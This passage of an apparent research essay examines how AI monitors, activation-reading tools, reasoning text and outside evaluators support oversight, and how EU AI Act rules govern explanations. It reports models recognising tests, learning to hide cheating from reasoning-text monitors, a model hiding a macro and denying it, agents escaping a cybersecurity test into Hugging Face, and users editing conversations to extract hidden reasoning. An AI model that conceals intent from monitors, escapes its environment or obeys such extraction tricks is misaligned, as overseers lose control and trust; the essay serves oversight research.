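The researchers also used the explanations to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning them. For each transcript, they generated explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a language model check whether any of the explanations referred to a test. Anthropic reports that at least one did on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The model never mentioned a test in its responses to the destructive-actions test. In ordinary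 conversations, the figure was below 1%.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one explanation in 50 is enough. If one explanation in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the rule would wrongly flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

of transcripts. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer than that, but they could be more common in transcripts that look like tests.

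Changing the tests gives better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote 11 tests to be more realistic, the measured recognition fell or stayed the same in all of them. It also rose and fell as expected when they pushed the activations towards or away from "testing". They therefore recommend using the figures to compare tests rather than to estimate the true rate of recognition. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method found less recognition than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

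The strongest evidence that the sentences help auditors comes from a version of the hidden-objective game in which an AI investigator could not search the target model's training data. The investigator found the hidden motivation in only 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The researchers had changed the marking rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which was reasonable but favoured the new tool. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but not the motivation behind them.

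Longer training didn't make false claims less common, but the researchers found that a claim is more likely to be true if it concerns a general theme or recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. An auditor can use these findings because she can generate and compare many explanations, unlike someone who receives a single sentence with an alert.

Compute also limits the method. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider explaining every token impractical for longer transcripts.

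### What outside evaluators can see

A release report is the developer's own account of its model, so readers have to trust it or rely on somebody independent who has seen more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it shares that information with evaluators rather than the public, and the evaluators can then publish their conclusions.

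Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require it to remove certain sensitive details.

These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether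 it supports the conclusions.

Despite the redaction rights, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI made similar arrangements in November 2026 with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) describe Apollo's approach of testing specific claims by the developer. For example,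 an evaluator might check whether monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect a model acting without authorisation.

It is unclear whether either arrangement lets evaluators read activations or run their own interpretability tools, although access like an employee's could allow this and Goodfire specialises in interpretability.

An earlier investigation shows that access to a company doesn't guarantee access to a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that a search of METR's 91-page report found no mention of activations or interpretability. The investigators also couldn't question the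 main model involved. Although they were auditors, they had the kind of evidence that a frontline reviewer sees.

### Monitors that run during training and use

Unlike an audit, which ends, a monitor keeps checking a model during training or use. It can trigger an automatic safeguard or send a case to a person, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. The primer warns that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and reasoning text.

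Monitors that read activations are also in use. A probe takes little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of research papers from January 2026, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe checks the traffic first and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes read all layers and judge the user's message together with the reply to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and judge only the user's message to detect cyberattacks.

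*Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes how sparse autoencoders were used to monitor the model's training. The process regularly sampled training transcripts, flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or cheating were unusually active (at the 99th percentile), grouped them and filtered the groups for worrying behaviour. The filtering is essential because a percentile threshold picks out the most extreme transcripts even if nothing is wrong with any of them.

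The newest monitors use tools that translate a model's activations into text. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, rather than to a complete account of how models work, partly because more of a model's reasoning may take place without appearing in its text. Anthropic now runs some monitors based on these tools in production, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because the tools are expensive to run, such monitors presumably read only selected activations or use cheaper tools than the ones described in May.

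Other monitors write explanations without reading activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess each conversation after it replies. The assessment gives the type of harm, a priority score for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so they would not reveal harms that both missed. But the paper reports that the system has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

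The model in this system writes a sentence explaining why it flagged a conversation, but that explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful. This may not matter much to a reviewer who can read the conversation, because she needs to decide whether it is harmful and the explanation only has to help her find the harmful part.

### Five thousand alerts for 95 harmful interactions

Most alerts can be false even when a monitor is very accurate. In a hypothetical example, a company's AI system handles 1,000,000 interactions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the rest. Staff would receive 95 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones.

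| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,095 | about 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of about 5,095 alerts are true, or 1.9%. If h is the share of interactions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

hd ÷ [hd + (1 − h)f].

Better detection barely changes the share of alerts that are true, which would be only 2.0% even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful interactions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise the share to 16%, because there would be only about 500 false alarms.

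A second check can also reduce false alerts. Suppose a language model reads every flagged interaction and passes on 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, reviewers receive about 336 alerts, of which about 86 are true. The share of alerts that are true rises from one in 54 to about one in four, but the system misses about 14 harmful interactions instead of 5.

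Without the second check, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time but would miss every harmful interaction the monitor had caught. A company that judged reviewers by average accuracy would therefore reward them for ignoring alerts.

In most of the experiments on explanations, the AI was right at least 65% of the time, and the main danger was that people would accept its mistakes. Reviewers who see 53 false alarms for every true one may instead learn to ignore the monitor, which would make underreliance their typical error. The experiments with lay people and clinicians didn't test this.

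### What a reviewer should see with an alert

Suppose the monitor on the bank's customer chatbot flags a conversation about a payslip. The bank could show its reviewer any of the following.

| Display | Invented example | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare alert | "Possible fraud" | Open the transcript |
| Score | "0.91" | Decide which transcripts to open first |
| Feature list | "forged document, 8.1; payslip, 5.4; urgency, 2.2" | Guess the subject |
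| Sentence | "The user wants to forge a payslip to get a loan." | Look for a specific request in the transcript |
| Transcript | A customer asks how to get her employer to correct her misspelt name | Decide that the alert is false |

In this example, only the transcript is enough to answer the question. The sentence describes the theme correctly but gets the intention wrong, and the feature list contains the same mistake, though it is harder to notice there.

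Some direct evidence supports showing transcripts. In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, a human researcher who read the most suspicious conversations caught saboteurs that an AI auditor's overall report had missed. But this was one researcher judging five models, not a reviewer with thousands of alerts. The lay people, clinicians and engineers in the other experiments weren't working through a queue of alerts either, so applying their results to alert reviewers is an inference.

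A score helps order the queue, but reviewers could easily misread it. Suppose the bank trained its probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, and a score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of harm in that mix. That score multiplies the odds of harm by about ten (0.91 ÷ 0.09). In real traffic, where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the chance of harm would then be only about one in 1,000. A reviewer who read 0.91 as a probability would overestimate the chance of harm by a factor of about 900. The bank could instead tell reviewers how many past alerts with similar scores turned out to be true. The students in Vicente and Matute's study made fewer mistakes after a warning about the AI's error rate, though a reviewer couldn't use such a figure to identify which alerts are false.

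The case for feature lists is weak. A reviewer can't check the labels, and a feature may be inactive on text that fits its label. A list could still help software send an alert to the right specialist, but nobody would need to read it for that.

A one-sentence explanation is more promising if it comes with the passage it refers to. In Kayser's study, when the AI was wrong, doctors who saw only a text explanation did worse than those who also saw a map of the relevant area. A highlighted passage could play a similar role to the map, and it would save time. Reading a 10,000-token transcript takes about half an hour, so reading 5,095 of them would take over 2,500 hours. If a highlighted passage let the reviewer decide in two minutes, the queue would take about 170 hours. The reviewer would still need access to the whole transcript, because some harmless-looking passages only make sense in context.

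A persuasive sentence could also make reviewers escalate far too many conversations. In the earlier invented example, an explanation made a person accept 15 percentage points more of the right advice and 30 points more of the wrong advice. With the same effect here, reviewers would escalate about 14 more harmful conversations and 1,500 more harmless ones, or about 105 harmless conversations for each harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the harm were a biological attack, but probably not if it were a forged payslip.

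### Alerts that the transcript cannot confirm

Transcripts are less useful for checking alerts that only an internal monitor can raise, though some of these are still easy to check. If a monitor flagged Mythos Preview for hiding its use of a macro, a reviewer who could read code would find both the macro and the line denying it. But if a monitor flagged a model for behaving well only because it had recognised a test, the transcript might look normal. The reviewer could dismiss the alert because she saw nothing wrong, or escalate it because the explanation sounded worrying, but she would not have verified it either way.

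Such alerts should go to an auditor, who can read the activations at neighbouring tokens, try a second tool, or suppress the relevant direction and run the model again. The reviewer's job would be to pass the case to the auditor and to pause the system if the possible harm were serious. The reviewer would need to know what the monitor may have detected and how often similar alerts have been correct, but would have no use for the activations.

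Reviewers also can't notice what the monitor misses, because they see only the alerts. In the invented example, 5 harmful interactions remain among about 994,905 that raised no alert. An auditor who checked a random 1,000 of these would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. She would learn more by running known harmful examples through the monitor and counting how many it caught. She could also add some of those examples to the reviewers' queue. Comparing the share that reviewers dismissed when shown a bare alert, a score or a sentence would be a better way to choose a display than asking them which one they liked.

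## Reasoning text kept for monitors and summarised for users

AI companies already let their monitors read a model's reasoning text, while customers see a summary or nothing. The companies' reasons for withholding this text might also apply to readings of a model's activations.

### OpenAI's decision in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and decided not to show users its raw reasoning text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the text, but explains only the last in any detail. If the text is faithful and legible, the company could search it for signs that the model is manipulating a user. For this to work, the model must be able to write freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the model to make this text follow company policy or please users. Without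 that training, the text might contain things the company didn't want users to see.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas in its answers and showed users a summary written by a model. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, developers who built products on o1 didn't get even the summary, though they paid for every token of reasoning.

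The software developer Simon Willison objected to the decision in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train models on its reasoning text, a practice known as distillation. The commercial and safety reasons both support secrecy, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

### What the companies show in late 2026

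The three largest American AI developers now follow much the same practice, which they describe in Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's guide to its Gemini models. These documents are for developers who build products with the models and decide whether to pass a summary on to their users.

| Company | Models covered | Raw reasoning text | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Never | On request for newer models |
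| Google | Gemini 2.5 and 3 | No | On request |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 and similar | No | On request, sometimes after an identity check on the organisation |

All three charge for the full reasoning text, including the parts that the customer never sees.

Anthropic has become more restrictive about showing its models' reasoning. It showed the raw reasoning text of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, then switched to summaries, and its newer models return no reasoning text unless a developer asks for a summary. Some of them may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. The company sends developers an encrypted copy of the text, which they return with the next message so that the model can continue. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some people had edited earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. The company now blocks such edits for some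 accounts and models. It treats copying a model through distillation as a safety problem too, arguing that the copy could gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

Even the summaries are sometimes shortened or missing. In July 2026 a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* that its summaries had shrunk to headings, while the company's paid developer interface still returned whole paragraphs. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the AI Security Institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyberattacks and found up to 80% of the summaries missing.

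### The training-pressure argument

The argument for hiding reasoning text from customers has several steps. Suppose the bank's chatbot displays its reasoning text to people asking about loans.

1. Customers read sentences such as "She sounds desperate, so she may accept a higher rate," and complain.
2. The bank asks the developer for reasoning text that customers will find acceptable.
3. The developer lowers the model's reward in training whenever it writes such a sentence.
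4. The model can earn the reward by no longer exploiting desperate customers, or by exploiting them without writing about it. A grader that sees only the reasoning text rewards both equally.
5. If the model learns to leave the sentence out, auditors lose the evidence that would have exposed it.

The following invented figures are for 1,000 conversations.

| | Customers exploited | Cases the model writes about | Cases the monitor flags |
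|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| After training, better behaviour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After training, better concealment | 20 | 2 | 2 |

In both outcomes the developer sees flags fall from 18 to 2 and could reasonably believe that it has fixed the problem.

Showing users a summary removes the pressure to train the model to reason politely, because the developer can make the summary polite without changing the model. Anthropic uses a separate model to summarise the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary.

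The third step is the weakest, because a developer can show customers the reasoning text without training on their reactions. The Chinese company DeepSeek already makes the raw reasoning text of its R1 model available. A company that does this could promise not to grade the text, but customer complaints would make the promise harder to keep, and outsiders would struggle to check it.

### Training on reasoning text, deliberate and accidental

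Experiments in 2025 broadly supported the last two steps. When researchers penalised models for writing about an intention to cheat, the models wrote about it less but could keep cheating, and monitors that read the text then missed the cheating. Some amounts of training don't have this effect, but it is hard to rule out when a company trains on reasoning text by mistake.

OpenAI accidentally let automated graders see reasoning text while training several models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the company's account of the mistake ("CoT" is chain of thought, or reasoning text, and "RL" is reinforcement learning). The graders saw the reasoning text in 1.5% of the training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning text in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found that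 seeing the text had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that monitoring the models worked about as well as before.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, mostly agreed that the harm was probably small. But its reviewer described how these checks could have missed harm. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected samples and the graders marked down only those, it could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall readability stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

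Both companies were already withholding raw reasoning text from users, so hiding it is not enough to keep it out of training or to keep it informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning text gives monitors less evidence than its predecessor's, mostly because it is shorter and more often empty or nearly so. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI tested this with instructions such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them in 60.9% of reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question, and Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk but still answered correctly.

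This is a serious loss for auditors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) said that monitoring reasoning text could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said after Astra's release that there was no good substitute for it.

### Whether the argument applies to activations

OpenAI mentions activation monitoring as one way to make up for less informative reasoning text. If companies come to rely on it, they may want to hide activation readings from customers for the same reason. The argument for hiding them is weaker, because a model writes its own reasoning text, while a separate tool, such as a probe or a natural language autoencoder, produces the activation readings. If customers dislike what the tool displays, the company can reword it or turn the display off without changing the activations,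 and auditors can keep using the original tool.

The argument would apply if the developer used the displayed reading to train the model. Suppose the bank's chatbot shows a sycophancy score and the developer penalises high scores. The model could become less sycophantic, or it could start representing sycophancy in a direction the probe doesn't read. An auditor with the same probe would see a low score in both cases. A milder version of the problem could arise without the penalty if the developer trained ten versions of the model and released the one with the lowest score.

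A developer could also train the tool to write reassuring sentences. This would leave the activations unchanged but mislead everyone who relied on the tool, so auditors would need a version not adjusted for customers. They should also have probes that the developer never uses in training. These could still fail, because training that hides a trait from one probe might hide it from similar ones. But auditors can build new probes for the same activations, whereas they can't recover a sentence that the model has learned not to write.

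### What customers and outsiders lose

The refused loan applicant has a good reason to want the raw reasoning text. If she reads there that three addresses in two years suggest she is avoiding creditors, she can reply with a letter from the employer who moved her. A summary that the model "considered housing stability" gives her much less to answer. Even if the raw text is unfaithful, she could see whether the letter changed the recommendation. Google advises developers who get an unexpected result to study the summary and use it to correct the model.

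Secrecy also makes the company's claims harder to check. Redwood Research's reviewer found OpenAI's account of the accidental grading reasonable, but wrote that it would not convince a reader who suspected the company of choosing its evidence selectively. The risk depends heavily on the amount of training involved, which is commercially sensitive. But a company can hide text from customers and still show it to independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute evidently saw some of Astra's raw reasoning, because it described the text as more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret.

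A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an image, a short description of a situation, and an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with its reasoning text. Most of the texts contained a deliberate flaw. When the text contradicted itself, 69.0% of people reported an error, as did 66.3% when it included an invented detail. Only 39.4% reported an error when an important step was missing, and 15.5% did when the text was sound. Confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% but did not make people trust the AI more.

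Park and colleagues didn't test summaries, but summaries leave out steps by design, so readers have even less reason to be suspicious of a gap. A summary of the bank chatbot's reasoning could omit the sentence about the desperate customer and still look complete.

### Whether visible reasoning helps people catch errors

Customers would lose less by not seeing the raw text if they couldn't make good use of it anyway. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, in groups of 25, had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four of which were wrong.

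| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Raw reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the raw reasoning text accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so they told the two apart better than people who saw only the answer. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right. However, each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, and even the 15-point improvement could be chance. The raw text also did not help people reject wrong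 answers, which is what a safeguard needs to do. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning text likewise gained mostly by rejecting good advice less often.

People rated the raw text helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided argument, which a different model wrote after the answer had been produced.

A larger experiment found a clearer drawback. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide which job candidates to hire. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both knew each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. Everyone made a decision before seeing the AI's advice and could change that decision afterwards.

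With the extra information, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw a short version and 81.7% if they saw a long one. The extra information raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because visible reasoning had slightly improved decisions in the first half, which left less room for improvement. Still, a loan officer may have facts about an applicant that the model doesn't have, and reading the model's reasoning could make her give those facts too little weight.

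The format of the reasoning also affects how well people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants. People preferred reasoning that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step text was better for finding errors. The preferred formats also led them to flag sound reasoning as wrong more often.

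### Private data and gaming

Explanations can expose private information. Anthropic notes that reasoning text may contain private details, and on several newer models only the account that created the text, or a linked account, can use it. This protects people who share a transcript without realising what the encrypted part contains. An activation reading could be more intrusive. If the bank showed its loan officers a probe's score for "recent immigrant", they would see a guess about something the applicant had chosen not to mention.

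Explanations can also help people game a system. An applicant who learns that frequent moves count against her might leave an address off the form, and a fraudster who learns which phrases trigger an alert can avoid them. But the bank should welcome some changes applicants make, such as paying off an overdue debt. It could therefore tell applicants the reasons for a refusal while keeping its fraud monitor's triggers secret.

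## European law and two proposals on who is told what

If the bank in the loan example operated in the European Union, it couldn't decide entirely for itself who sees what. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives information rights to organisations that use AI, to people affected by their decisions and to public authorities. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

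Most of the Act's detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The bank's loan model would therefore be high-risk, and its fraud monitor would not.

### What the bank and its loan officers must receive

A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the system's tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it or threaten people's rights. When appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

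Two items in the instructions concern explanations. The provider must describe any technical ability the system has to give information relevant to explaining its output, and must include information that helps deployers interpret that output. Both items are qualified by "where applicable", and neither names a method. aai-institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explainability techniques as one way to help meet these requirements. A saliency map or a plain sentence could probably qualify, as could an explanation drawn from the model's internals.

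Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system in use, such as loan officers. The system must enable them to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it, according to the main list of requirements, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes. The list mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what overseers might take into account, so it doesn't oblige a provider to build new tools.

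Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough, because a system's design and the setting where people use it also cause the bias. The experiments support their doubt. Vicente and Matute's best-informed students followed bad advice most often, and many clinicians followed biased models even when an explanation exposed the fault.

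Article 14 could even count against some explanations. Its first paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". If a bank's tests showed that officers caught fewer errors with a feature list than without one, the provider would struggle to argue that the list helped meet this requirement.

Article 26 puts duties on the bank as a deployer. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a guide from an Austrian regulator, says that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and inform the provider when necessary, so officers' reports of odd recommendations can reach the engineers. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that a neighbouring article requires organisations that use AI to assess credit to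 examine its effects on fundamental rights.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, loosened a related duty. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to help staff develop that knowledge and don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### What a refused applicant can ask for

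The part of Article 26 quoted by the compliance company Blue Note Logic requires the bank to tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. Article 86 also gives her a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

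She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, even if a loan officer made the final choice. The bank might write that the system recommended refusal, an officer reviewed and accepted the recommendation, and the main elements were an overdue debt and three addresses in two years. A list of autoencoder features with scores would be a poor substitute because she couldn't understand it.

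BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, "unstable housing" would be too vague an explanation, because the applicant wouldn't learn that a letter from her employer might help.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent right. In a 2025 judgment about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step would be concise and intelligible enough to satisfy the GDPR. It suggested that a company could instead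 tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The bank's letter can only be as accurate as the bank's knowledge of its model. If the model treats frequent moves as a sign that the applicant is an immigrant, the explanation "three addresses in two years" leaves out the most important fact, and nobody at the bank may know it. The right to an explanation is therefore more useful to the applicant if an auditor has already examined the model.

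### What inspectors can see

Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other ways of testing or found them insufficient. For a bank's loan model, the authority would normally be the financial supervisor. The article doesn't mention weights or activations, so an inspector who wanted to train a probe would have to argue that other powers cover access to them.

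Article 92 concerns general-purpose models, such as a language model that might underlie a loan system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate such a model when the information it has requested is insufficient or when it is investigating risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. A programming interface usually returns only text, but "other technical means" looks broad enough to include activations.

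The July amendments left both articles unchanged but added a more direct power. The new Article 75a lets the AI Office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". A company that gives incorrect or incomplete explanations during an inspection risks daily penalties. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Companies can't refuse such an order, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI admitted their outside evaluators voluntarily.

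None of these provisions routinely requires a provider to produce a feature-level explanation, but the AI Office could probably demand one in a particular case under Article 75a.

Another July change may be at least as useful to auditors. They may need data on applicants' ethnicity to find out whether address history acts as a proxy for it, but data protection law normally restricts such data. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process it to detect and correct bias, if no other data would work and they follow strict safeguards.

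### Which rules apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, such as the loan model, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices.

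Articles 74, 86 and 92 belong to a chapter that kept its original date, so they formally began to apply in August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The amended text doesn't settle whether the applicant has a right to an explanation under the Act before then. A bank could argue that she doesn't. She could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III and that legislators chose not to postpone the article.

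Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems introduced before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that introduced a loan model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could stay outside the high-risk rules, and perhaps outside Article 86 too. But companies replace language models often, so few banks could rely on this exemption for long.

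For a loan refused by a system that the Act fully covers, the rules would work as follows.

| Person | What she could obtain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Notice that the bank uses a high-risk system (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Applicant | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute until December 2027 |
| Loan officer | Training, authority to override, and any interpretation tools supplied (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
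| Loan officer, through the bank | Instructions with tested accuracy and known limits (Article 13) | 2 December 2027 |
| Inspector | Documentation, data and, as a last resort, source code (Article 74) | 2 August 2026, though most duties she would check apply later |

Nobody listed in the table automatically receives the probe's score of 0.91 for "recent immigrant". But the applicant can complain to the authority under Article 85, and an inspector could then check thousands of refusals for a pattern that neither the applicant nor the officer could see.

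### Experts, auditors and translators

The Act doesn't specify who should examine a model's internals or how the findings should reach everyone else. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a position paper from 2026, proposes a division of labour. Its eight requirements cover four kinds of work:

1. Experts in the field, such as doctors or lending specialists, define what safe behaviour means.
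2. Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits, which are groups of connected components inside the model, and test whether they have the expected effect.
3. Readers outside the technical team receive the findings in their own terms, with an estimate of how much the explanation covers.
4. After a correction, auditors check that it lasts and has no harmful side effects.

The coverage estimate would be new to most people who read explanations. As an invented example of one way to calculate it, suppose the applicant scores 40 and needs 60 for approval. An auditor switches off the circuit that responds to changes of address, and her score rises to 52. The circuit accounts for 12 of the 20 missing points, so the coverage is

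12 ÷ 20 = 60%.

If the bank told her only that she had moved too often, she might expect her employer's letter to get her the loan. She would learn from the coverage figure that something else also counted against her, and that the bank would still refuse her at 52 points.

The figure could also understate a circuit's importance, because networks often have several routes to the same result and another circuit may take over when the auditor switches one off. A circuit that explains this refusal might explain few others, so the auditor would need a separate estimate for the whole loan book.

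According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully with measured coverage. The first failure limits auditors to small parts of a model, such as the curve detectors that took experts so much work. The second matters most to officers and applicants, who, unlike auditors, can't work with untranslated findings.

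Auditors' findings also need checking. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a platform where researchers would share replications and partial results, develop guidelines, and track which arguments each claim depends on. If a later study discredited a method, this record could help a regulator find the audits that relied on that method.

### A doctor who corrects the model herself

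*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, an Oxford research agenda by Barez, proposes giving much of the technical auditor's work to an AI agent. A doctor could then question a model in ordinary medical language and tell it what to change.

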